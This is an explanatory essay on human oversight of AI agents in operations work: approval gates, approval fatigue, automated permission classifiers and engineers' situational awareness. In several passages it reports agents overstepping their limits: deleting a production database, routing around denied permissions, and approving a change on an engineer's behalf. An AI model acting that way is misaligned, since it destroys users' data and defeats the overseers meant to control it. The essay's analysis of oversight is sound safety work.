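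Selective reporting can also hide AI's part in an outage. A company that sells AI tools has a reason to describe a failure as user error, and an engineer may not mention having asked an AI tool for advice. The fullest accounts here come from the founders of small organisations, who can publish what they like. Grigorev was the only developer on his project, so no colleague could question the deletion. His case is probably better evidence about working alone with an agent than about how a large operations team would fare.

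Surveys that count affected organisations don't show how often AI-written changes cause outages. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code. That figure is consistent with very different failure rates. If one AI-written change in 100 causes an outage, a company has about an 80% chance of at least one outage after 160 changes. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance reaches 80% after about 1,600 changes, which a large company could make very quickly.

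Comparing AI agents' errors with human errors is even harder. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no counts to support this. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, harshly criticizes Amazon's habit of blaming its engineers but doesn't think the company's outages were unusually frequent or severe.

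Even complete counts of outages could be misleading if agents and people do different work. If engineers give agents the routine changes and keep the risky ones, agents should fail less often than people, and an equal failure rate would suggest that agents are less reliable at comparable work. A fair comparison would need changes of similar difficulty, made with the same permissions and the same review.

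## Can human approval catch an agent's mistakes?

Grigorev approved the command that deleted his own production database. Requiring approval helps only if the engineer would reject a bad proposal. Engineers who can't tell a good repair from a bad one need better evidence. An engineer's judgment may also get worse after dozens of proposals, and one who has stopped reading them needs fewer requests.

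### Judging a single proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, an engineer might approve a restart of the shop's payment service when the new release needs rolling back. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation didn't point it out. The engineer might ignore a climbing memory graph because the agent has reported nothing unusual. An approval gate can prevent only errors of commission, because an agent that misses a fault proposes no action to approve.

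Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, which means checking automation too little. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. During an incident, an on-call engineer is usually reading logs and answering colleagues while the agent's request waits. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that people blame complacency too readily, and that errors of omission may instead come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, which varies with the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. If they are right, telling engineers to be more careful won't help much.

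Few experiments have used on-call engineers. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports one, which tested Microsoft's own system of the same name. The system uses a language model to break troubleshooting guides and records of past repairs into small steps, each linked to what should come next. Engineers carry out the steps it has no tools for.

Twenty engineers, some newly hired and some experienced, each handled five incidents, which the researchers had classed as simple or hard from past records. For each incident, half the engineers used Nissist and half worked by hand.

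| Result with Nissist | Simple incidents | Hard incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired without human intervention | 77.19% | 52.63% |
| Steps that needed a person | 11.28% | 15.79% |
| Average number of turns | 2.56 | 5.74 |
| Reduction in time to mitigate, compared with working by hand | 98.93% | 94.85% |

Nissist seems to have saved time mostly by taking the engineer out of the work. An and colleagues kept each experiment to between 30 minutes and an hour per engineer. Even if a simple incident took a full hour by hand, a 98.93% reduction would leave 39 seconds, which is enough time for software to run several queries but hardly enough for a person to weigh a diagnosis.

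The paper gives no absolute times and doesn't test whether chance could explain the differences. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the design. If twenty engineers handled five incidents each and used Nissist for half of the 100 attempts, they made 50 attempts with it, and no whole number of successes out of 50 or fewer gives 77.19%. An and colleagues may have averaged the results without explaining how.

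The study shows that Nissist can be very fast on incidents that its guides and records cover. The more serious gap is that the study didn't test engineers with wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether they would have stopped Nissist from carrying out a wrong step.

### When the advice is wrong

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how people respond to wrong AI advice in a simulated hospital task. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to each review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Every case included the patient's vital signs and test results. Participants worked with no AI help, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with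 AI notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both.

Participants performed well if they worried more about the emergency patients than about the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The fall can exceed 100% because the measure is a gap between two ratings. If someone working without AI rates emergencies 3 points higher than other patients, a 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% fall closes it, and a 110% fall turns it into −0.3 points, so this person worries slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

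The misleading predictions made nurses do worse on cases they handled easily on their own. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the explanatory notes had very little influence when a prediction was also on the screen, even if the highlighted data didn't support that prediction. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants thought about the case. They don't think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI, which fits Alberdi and colleagues' doubts about complacency.

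Averaging over all cases would have hidden this. If an AI raises performance by 60% when it is right and lowers it by 110% when it is wrong, and it is right nine times out of ten, people do 43% better on average with it. But they do worse than chance on the tenth of cases where it is wrong, which are the cases an approval gate exists to catch.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI that researchers had set up to be wrong on some scans. On those scans, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 22% among radiologists with little or moderate experience. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell to 45%.

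The exact percentages probably don't apply to on-call work, because most of Morey's participants were students and had to judge each patient from a fixed display. An engineer who doubts an agent can run another query, or roll back the release and see whether the errors stop. The engineer also gets a written diagnosis instead of a percentage, which gives them more to check, but a fluent explanation may be more persuasive than a red bar.

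One finding that probably does carry over is that engineers who can diagnose a fault alone won't necessarily reject an agent's wrong diagnosis of it. People who work on incidents have already drawn a similar lesson. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports a discussion between Uptime Labs, Chime and Rootly that cites research, discussed by Reed, with the same pattern of gains from correct advice and losses from misleading advice. To test its approval gate, a company would therefore have to give its engineers some bad proposals and count how many they reject. They might reject more if asked to form their own view before seeing the agent's.

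### What the reviewer can see

Even an alert reviewer can't catch a mistake that isn't visible in the approval request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. Sending it is harmful only because of the rows the agent added earlier.

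Grigorev's deletion had the same structure, because the command became dangerous only when Claude unpacked the archive.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and had each approve or deny 12 requests from an office agent. Half the requests broke a rule the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
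|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's rule and a full log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two displays contain the same facts, and the difference between them could be due to chance. An engineer who handles 50 requests a week would spend only about 14 more minutes a week reading the last display instead of the first. The message in the Azure demonstration has one cause, one repair and two buttons, which gives the approver little more information than the first display.

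These volunteers weren't engineers, but they had good reason to be suspicious because half of the requests they saw were harmful. Even with the best display, they approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

More detail can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on checking an agent that browses the web. In the first, the agent listed its steps with summaries, as many agents do. Asked to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the person and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who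 missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Google's AI Operator shows approvers the agent's reasoning step by step, so they could make the same mistake if the agent investigates the wrong service in an orderly way.

### When the requests keep coming

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when engineers approve many harmless requests and learn that reading them makes no difference. If 4% of requests are harmful, an engineer who approves everything unread still makes the right decision 96% of the time, and may not discover the harmful approvals for weeks.

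The best measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do read plans, although some of those rejections must be matters of taste, which rarely come up with a single command.

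Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

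The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue is the smaller part of the failure, since testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and an engineer responsible for the shop's payments would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

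That check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding a person behind it would have raised the total in this test to only 89.6%.

However, the check may miss mistakes that matter to an on-call engineer, because it looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Restarting the payment service is none of these, so the check would probably not block a restart even if the agent had misdiagnosed the fault. The check also performs worse on real cases than on planted ones. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to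 production infrastructure themselves.

Other evidence points to weak review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. In most cases where the agent overstepped its bounds, a person had explicitly approved the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

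Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. These practitioners checked an agent more or less closely depending on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. Microsoft advises giving an agent more autonomy once a team has consistently approved its recommendations, but approval records don't show whether the engineer was careful or tired.

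### Reviewers of AI-written code

Approving an agent's changes through code review gives people more time, but they may still become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers on public projects over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest.

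Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The AI agents' changes weren't getting smaller either.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers have less to say about code with fewer faults. All the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that is probably time in a queue, so it is weak evidence of how long reviewers spent reading. Separating habituation from rising quality would require counting the faults that reviewers missed.

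### A model of limited attention

Asking for more approvals could make a system less safe if every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) derives this from a mathematical model and involved no human reviewers.

In the model, a program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. The chance that this person makes the right decision is

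r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests the person has reviewed and C is the person's capacity. The reviewer is perfect up to request C, then loses two percentage points with each further request, and levels off at 20%. With a capacity of 25, a dangerous action that arrives as request 60 has a 30% chance of being stopped. If the program had let 30 harmless requests through without review, the same action would have arrived as request 30 and had a 90% chance.

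Turan applied the model to 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents and varied the threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

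The finding that reviewing everything is never the safest choice follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from real people. The levels are also unrealistic, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than an on-call engineer would see.

Two other assumptions in the model matter for operations. The first is that the reviewer's attention never recovers, but an engineer who gets 50 requests over a week sleeps between them. The second is that the reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even when fresh. If people start that low, sending them fewer requests preserves much less attention.

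The program that selects actions for human approval must also determine which ones are risky, and that judgment is open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Real engineers might disagree less, but a team would have to settle such differences before setting a threshold.

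### Fewer requests, read more carefully

Sending engineers fewer requests to review can reduce the number of harmful actions that go ahead without eliminating them. In a hypothetical team, an agent makes 50 requests a week, two of which are harmful. A hurried engineer reviews them all and catches 30% of the harmful ones, so an average of 1.4 harmful actions go ahead each week. The team then sends only the ten riskiest requests for review. These include 90% of the harmful ones, and the engineer, who now has time to read, catches 70% of those, which lowers the average to 0.74 a week.

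The number of harmful actions that go ahead is

2 × (1 − share sent for review × share the reviewer catches)

which gives 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or 0.74 a week. About 0.54 of these get past the engineer, and 0.2 never reach anyone. The new arrangement roughly halves the harm, but only if both assumptions hold.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests sent for review | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions that go ahead each week |
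|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 50 in a hurry | 100% | 30% | 1.40 |
| Review ten carefully | 90% | 70% | 0.74 |
| Review ten carefully, after poor sorting | 50% | 70% | 1.30 |
| Review ten in a hurry | 90% | 30% | 1.46 |

Sorting can't catch anything by itself, so all the benefit comes from the engineer catching more of the harmful requests they review. With that improvement, the team does slightly better than before even if sorting is so poor that half the harmful requests skip review. If the engineer reads ten requests as carelessly as fifty, the team does slightly worse. The engineer's catch rate has to rise above about 33% before there is any benefit.

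A lighter load is far from certain to raise the catch rate from 30% to 70%. With Anthropic's figures of 5% for a tired reviewer and 17% for a fresh one, the number of harmful actions approved would fall only from 1.9 a week to about 1.7. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, better evidence raised the share of harmful requests that people caught from 45% to 76%, with the number of requests unchanged. A team would probably need to both send fewer requests and show more evidence with each one. The sorting may also help engineers stay attentive a little, because they would find something wrong more often. Nearly one in five of the remaining requests is harmful, compared with one in 25 before.

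The calculation also counts every harmful action equally. The 0.2 harmful actions a week that skip review add up to about ten a year. If all ten were unnecessary restarts, they would be a nuisance, but one deleted database could close the shop. So it would make sense to sort requests by how hard the action is to undo, as well as by how likely it is to be wrong.

### Brandwine's case against routine approval

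The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, thinks companies rely too much on approval. He argues that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do it well at first, then acceptably, and soon poorly. He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually misses a real emergency. He calls the underlying process normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice.

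Brandwine instead proposes "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs distinguish what an agent did on a person's behalf from what that person did directly. Whoever deploys an agent is responsible for any outage its scripts cause, even if they didn't approve the scripts. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which is narrowed for each task.

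These controls also have weaknesses. Brandwine describes agents that are asked to upgrade a database and become fixed on deleting and recreating it, much as Kiro reportedly did with Cost Explorer's environment. When such an agent is denied permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine says that explaining why the action is forbidden and telling the agent not to affect production works far better, but accepts that none of the layers is foolproof.

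Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that reviewers get worse with repetition. Companies could still have reason to keep approval, for example because it establishes who is responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says agents must be able to pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. After an outage, such a record shows who accepted the risk and what they knew.

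Accountability is the weakest defence of the approval gate, because Brandwine's scheme also names a responsible person, and does so before anything goes wrong. Requiring approval can even make accountability worse. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that keeping a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". If a company sends an engineer hundreds of requests with little evidence and then blames the engineer for approving a bad one, the gate has protected the company instead of the service. InfoQ's account describes a related problem, in which people remain responsible for decisions they no longer have the expertise to make confidently.

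The case for requiring approval is stronger when an action is rare and irreversible. Brandwine objects to repeated requests, but a request to delete production data should be rare enough that nobody gets used to it. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and a single approval request beforehand might have saved it. Reviewing such requests takes only a few minutes a year, and an engineer who catches only half of the harmful ones still prevents half of the disasters.

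Making approval requests rare isn't enough, since the deletion Grigorev approved was also a one-off. A request to approve an irreversible action needs to show exactly what would be lost and whether a backup exists outside the affected system.

AWS still advises customers to require a person's approval before an agent's code merges, alongside automated security checks, and Amazon's retail business reportedly planned more senior reviews after its March outages. Bilal and colleagues likewise treat approval as one of several safeguards, with policy checks before a change and a canary release and rollback after it. If a reviewer misses a bad repair, the canary release may still expose it, provided the harm shows up quickly.

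The remaining argument for approval is that it keeps somebody informed. An engineer who approves a restart of the payment service at 2 a.m. at least knows about the restart when checkout slows down again at 4. But people can also follow an agent's work without approving every step. The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is harder for an on-call engineer, who may be asleep while the agent works.

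## What happens to situational awareness when the agent investigates first?

When an agent can't fix an incident, it wakes the engineer, who has to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has changed. How hard that is depends on what the agent did, what it wrote down and what the engineer knew beforehand.

### Paged at minute 14

The shop lets its agent restart services and adjust a few settings without approval. Each of the payment service's ten servers has a connection pool, a fixed number of database connections that its requests take turns using. With 20 connections per server, the service has 200. The number it needs is roughly

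connections in use = payments per second × seconds each payment holds a connection

The service handles 100 payments a second and each holds a connection for 0.2 seconds, so it normally needs 20 connections. But the afternoon's release changed a query so that it reads every order placed since midnight, which makes it slower as orders accumulate. By evening each payment holds a connection for a little over 2 seconds. The service then needs more than 200 connections, so payments queue and some time out.

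The agent restarts the service at minute 3, which throws away the queue, and again at minute 7, after the queue builds up again. At minute 10 it finds the pools full and enlarges each one to 40 connections. Payments stop timing out. But the database slows down with more queries running at once, and each payment soon holds its connection for 3.6 seconds, so the payment service uses 360 connections. The order service needs another 150 connections to the same database, which accepts at most 500. Orders start to fail at minute 13. A minute later the agent pages the engineer, because it has no permission to change the database.

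The agent writes that the payment service ran out of connections, that two restarts and larger pools have stopped the payment errors, and that the order service can't reach the database. It recommends raising the database's connection limit.

| Endsley's level | What the engineer has at minute 14 | What the engineer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Failing orders, a low payment error rate and a list of the agent's actions | The time of each action, and the query that has been slowing down since the afternoon |
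| Comprehension | Two apparent faults, the first already repaired | The knowledge that one slow query caused both, and that the larger pools moved the failure from payments to orders |
| Projection | An expectation that a higher limit will rescue orders | The knowledge that a higher limit lets even more slow queries run at once, and that shrinking the pools would bring back the payment errors |

Raising the limit would probably work for a few minutes, which would make the wrong explanation look right.

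The engineer also needs to know about the agent. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes awareness of the task from awareness of the AI system and of how people and the system divide the work. At minute 14, the engineer may not know whether the agent has stopped or is about to restart the payment service a third time.

A fairer comparison is with an engineer whom the monitoring software paged at minute 2, since one who was asleep at minute 0 had no awareness of the incident to lose. The paged engineer might well have restarted the service twice too, but would have watched checkout recover and fail again, and would have noticed that the order errors began just after the pool change. When the agent acts first, the engineer loses the 12 minutes they would have spent working this out.

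### What the engineer knew beforehand

Now suppose the engineer believes payments and orders have separate databases. That was true until four months ago, when an agent moved both onto one database to save money. Even a perfect timeline of the evening might not help this engineer much, because they would see no reason for a payment setting to affect orders.

A team could tell these problems apart in a practice exercise by giving the engineer a complete timeline and enough time to read it. Anything the engineer still misunderstands probably comes from a stale or incomplete mental model, which a better handover message wouldn't fix.

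Brent Chapman, who runs the incident-management consulting practice Great Circle, expects stale mental models to become common. He argues that engineers who deploy, tune and troubleshoot a service learn its dependencies, how it fails and what it looks like when healthy. They don't set out to learn this, so nobody notices when an agent takes over the work and the learning stops. Chapman describes an engineer who knew a deployment pipeline well from building and repairing it, but whose mental model is "possibly six months stale" after AI tools took over much of the work. This loss of knowledge happens before an incident starts, so it affects even companies that use no AI in incident response.

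Chapman's main example is auto-scaling software, which predates AI agents. It adds servers when traffic rises, and it works so well that engineers stop thinking about it. Then it starts so many new servers that their connection requests overwhelm the database. The new servers time out before they are ready, so the software starts more. The engineers who respond have to understand scaling behaviour that none of them has dealt with for a long time. He thinks AI will cause the same loss of familiarity across more kinds of work, and within months rather than the decades it took in aviation.

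Chapman offers no measurements, and he sells help with incidents. The argument is plausible, but it probably applies much more to some operational work than to other work. To size a connection pool, an engineer has to find out how many services share the database, but restarting the same server every night teaches very little after the first week.

Some changes also reduce how much an engineer needs to know. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko says that moving Google's teams onto common platforms for releases, monitoring and incident response let a typical reliability engineer manage a wider range of systems. If agents made services more alike, an engineer might understand more of them with less practice on each. An agent that gave every service its own custom settings would have the opposite effect.

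### Out of the loop

Human-factors researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of taking over a task from automation after a period of not doing it oneself. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of AI that follows human-written rules. When the system failed, people with low situational awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss was most likely caused by a shift from active to passive processing of information.

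An on-call engineer who checks whether the connection pools are full must first have a theory about connections, then decide what the result means for that theory. An engineer who reads in the agent's message that the pools were full can skip both steps and still feel informed.

Other experiments had similar results. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers caught more than 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines themselves. They caught far fewer when automation did the monitoring while they handled two other tasks, but this decline disappeared when watching the automation was their only task. In another experiment,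 pilots with more automation and nothing to do thought about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

Boredom and wandering attention are probably a smaller part of the problem for on-call engineers, who don't watch the agent all night. The lack of active processing applies to them much more, because an engineer who is asleep while the agent investigates isn't processing any of the information.

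Automated systems' displays can also mislead people. Gouraud and colleagues describe a fatal crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, where the pilots entered the descent in the wrong units and the aircraft came down far more steeply than they expected. The unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display. A message that lists the agent's actions without their times similarly omits information that engineers need to interpret it.

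Automation can also hide a fault while it grows, as Bainbridge warned. Reed gives the example of an autopilot that keeps a plane straight despite a faulty rudder. It corrects a little more each minute until it reaches its limit and switches off, and the plane suddenly swings to one side. The shop's agent does something similar when it enlarges the connection pools. With 200 connections and 100 payments a second, payments start to queue when each one holds a connection for more than 2 seconds. Doubling the connections to 400 raises that limit to 4 seconds. The query can then get twice as slow before the original alert goes off again, and the agent hasn't made it any faster.

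The engineer then has to reconstruct what the agent did. An unordered list of two restarts and a pool change fits three possible sequences. The engineer has an obvious reason to suspect the pool change only if they know that it came last, three minutes before the first failed order. The restarts may also have destroyed evidence, such as the service's record of which requests were waiting.

Reed points out that tracing an algorithm's decisions was already difficult with ordinary automation and may be impossible with AI. An engineer can read a script afterwards to see why it acted as it did, but an AI agent might choose differently given the same evidence again. Reed adds that even ordinary automation, which seems predictable in hindsight, seems to have a will of its own during an incident, when people are under pressure and want it to stop.

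### What 18 experiments found

The main attempt to find out whether these problems get worse as automation does more is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and by the results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, −1 that it always went with a lower one, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

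| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and hurt when it failed. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. A company can't tell from the agent's routine results how well its engineers will cope without it, and better results may even mean they will cope worse.

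The results for awareness are less consistent than the average suggests. Five experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found more awareness. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had one of the strongest negative results, but one of the two positive results came from another Endsley paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999).

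The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do about it. Six experiments included this change, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. Their average score was −0.90, which is striking but based on very little evidence.

If the boundary between analysis and choosing an action is real, a company can't rule out an out-of-the-loop problem just by denying an operations agent write access. An agent that recommends a rollback has already chosen an action, even if the engineer carries it out. Amazon's agent stayed closer to analysis by leaving the engineer to weigh two possible causes, although it too recommended a next step.

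It is uncertain how much of this applies to on-call work. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, such as pilots; most of the others used students. The breakdowns were also simpler in one way, because participants had to resume a task by hand after the automation stopped, whereas the shop's engineer has to take over a system that the agent has changed. Jamieson and Skraaning call the criteria for selecting the experiments reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any fairly complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather develop principles by observing complex ones.

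### Endsley's ironies of AI

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* updates Bainbridge's argument with five ironies. Endsley's paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

One of Endsley's five ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, looks outdated. Endsley based it on ChatGPT and other 2023 systems, arguing that they lacked a model of cause and effect and would struggle with new situations. The perfect scores on Edge Delta's test are hard to reconcile with that argument. But the other four ironies are about people, and Endsley expects them to get worse as AI improves.

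More capable systems are harder to understand, partly because they keep changing. An engineer learns from experience how the agent behaves, but that knowledge can become outdated. Suppose an engineer learns in March that the agent often mistakes a lost cache for a shortage of servers. By October, the team has changed the agent's model twice and added 50 lessons to its instructions. The engineer may now distrust a correct diagnosis of a server shortage and miss new mistakes the agent has started making.

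Capable AI also weakens people's usual defence against being badly informed. People who know they have lost track of a situation tend to act cautiously and gather more information. But they are poor at recognising when they have lost track. In Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their own awareness barely correlated with their scores on objective tests. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, although 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. The engineer at minute 14 could also overestimate their awareness, because reading a clear message in the middle of the night feels like understanding the incident.

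Two of the ironies are about how the AI system communicates. People tend to anchor on an AI recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, so the recommendation determines which evidence they look at. At the shop, the agent has recommended a higher connection limit. An engineer who checks this will look up the limit, find that the database has reached it, and feel reassured. The check is sensible and accurate, but it doesn't lead the engineer to the slow query.

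Fluent language makes this worse by removing the clues people use to judge information. Endsley lists several, including the information's source, its age, and whether other data conflict with it. A graph of payment times would show the engineer that they had been rising since the afternoon, but the true statement "payment errors have stopped" would not. Reed makes a related point about colleagues, who can sound confident or doubtful when they say "I think we should do this", while text from an AI tool tends to sound equally sure in both cases.

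None of this means an agent should write less. Reed notes that in the experiment with nurses and nursing students, the AI's errors harmed results less when it only pointed out relevant data than when it also gave a prediction. The shop's agent might have sent a more useful message by showing the payment times and the time of each action without recommending anything.

### Several people and an agent

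So far the engineer has been alone, but serious incidents usually involve several people, each of whom knows only part of the system. Hochstein considers what agents do for such a group in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity. In his example of an overloaded database, the people who run it can see that the pattern of queries has changed, but only the team that sends the queries can explain why. The same would be true of the shop's slow query.

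Incident management is the work of coordinating these people. An incident manager tracks the harm to customers, the current theories, and who is testing which one. This maintains what Hochstein calls common ground, a shared understanding of what is happening. He wrote in a February 2026 post that AI products were concentrating on diagnosis and repair, and that he knew of none that did this coordination. A commenter replied that their company, Vibranium Labs, was building one.

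Hochstein thinks an agent is extremely useful to someone who has just joined an incident and asks what is going on, but the answer soon goes out of date. At the shop, the agent acted at minutes 3, 7 and 10, and orders began to fail at minute 13. If five people joined at different times and each asked for a summary once, they could easily have five different pictures of the incident. Even if every summary was correct, the group could still be confused, because nobody would know that the others had different pictures. To prevent this, Hochstein argues, an agent would have to notice who was struggling and step in without being asked. To do that, it would need a model of what each person believes.

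Hochstein also worries about fixation, which affects both people and AI agents: they keep following one theory although it leads nowhere. Groups have a defence, because someone else can ask how they know the problem isn't something different. At the shop, a colleague from the payments team might ask why payments need so many connections at all. Hochstein is convinced that no single agent will ever escape fixation completely, so some incidents will always need several responders, whether people, agents or both. GPT-6.1 Sol's tendency to repeat its wrong answers gives this prediction some support. If every responder starts from the same agent's summary, the group may lose some of its defence.

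According to Reed, an automated system is harder to work with than a colleague because it can act by itself, and has the authority to do so, but lacks three abilities that coordination depends on. People can direct their attention to one thing, so a colleague can ask what they are looking at. A colleague can also redirect that attention to something more urgent. And people who have worked together for a long time can predict each other's actions, perhaps correctly 80% or 90% of the time.

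This is no longer entirely true of AI agents. Engineers at Google can redirect AI Operator's investigation, and Claude posts its work in Slack, where the team can see it. Predictability is still a problem, as shown by Reed's story about Claude approving a change on an engineer's behalf. To redirect an agent, someone also has to be paying attention and know that it has gone wrong.

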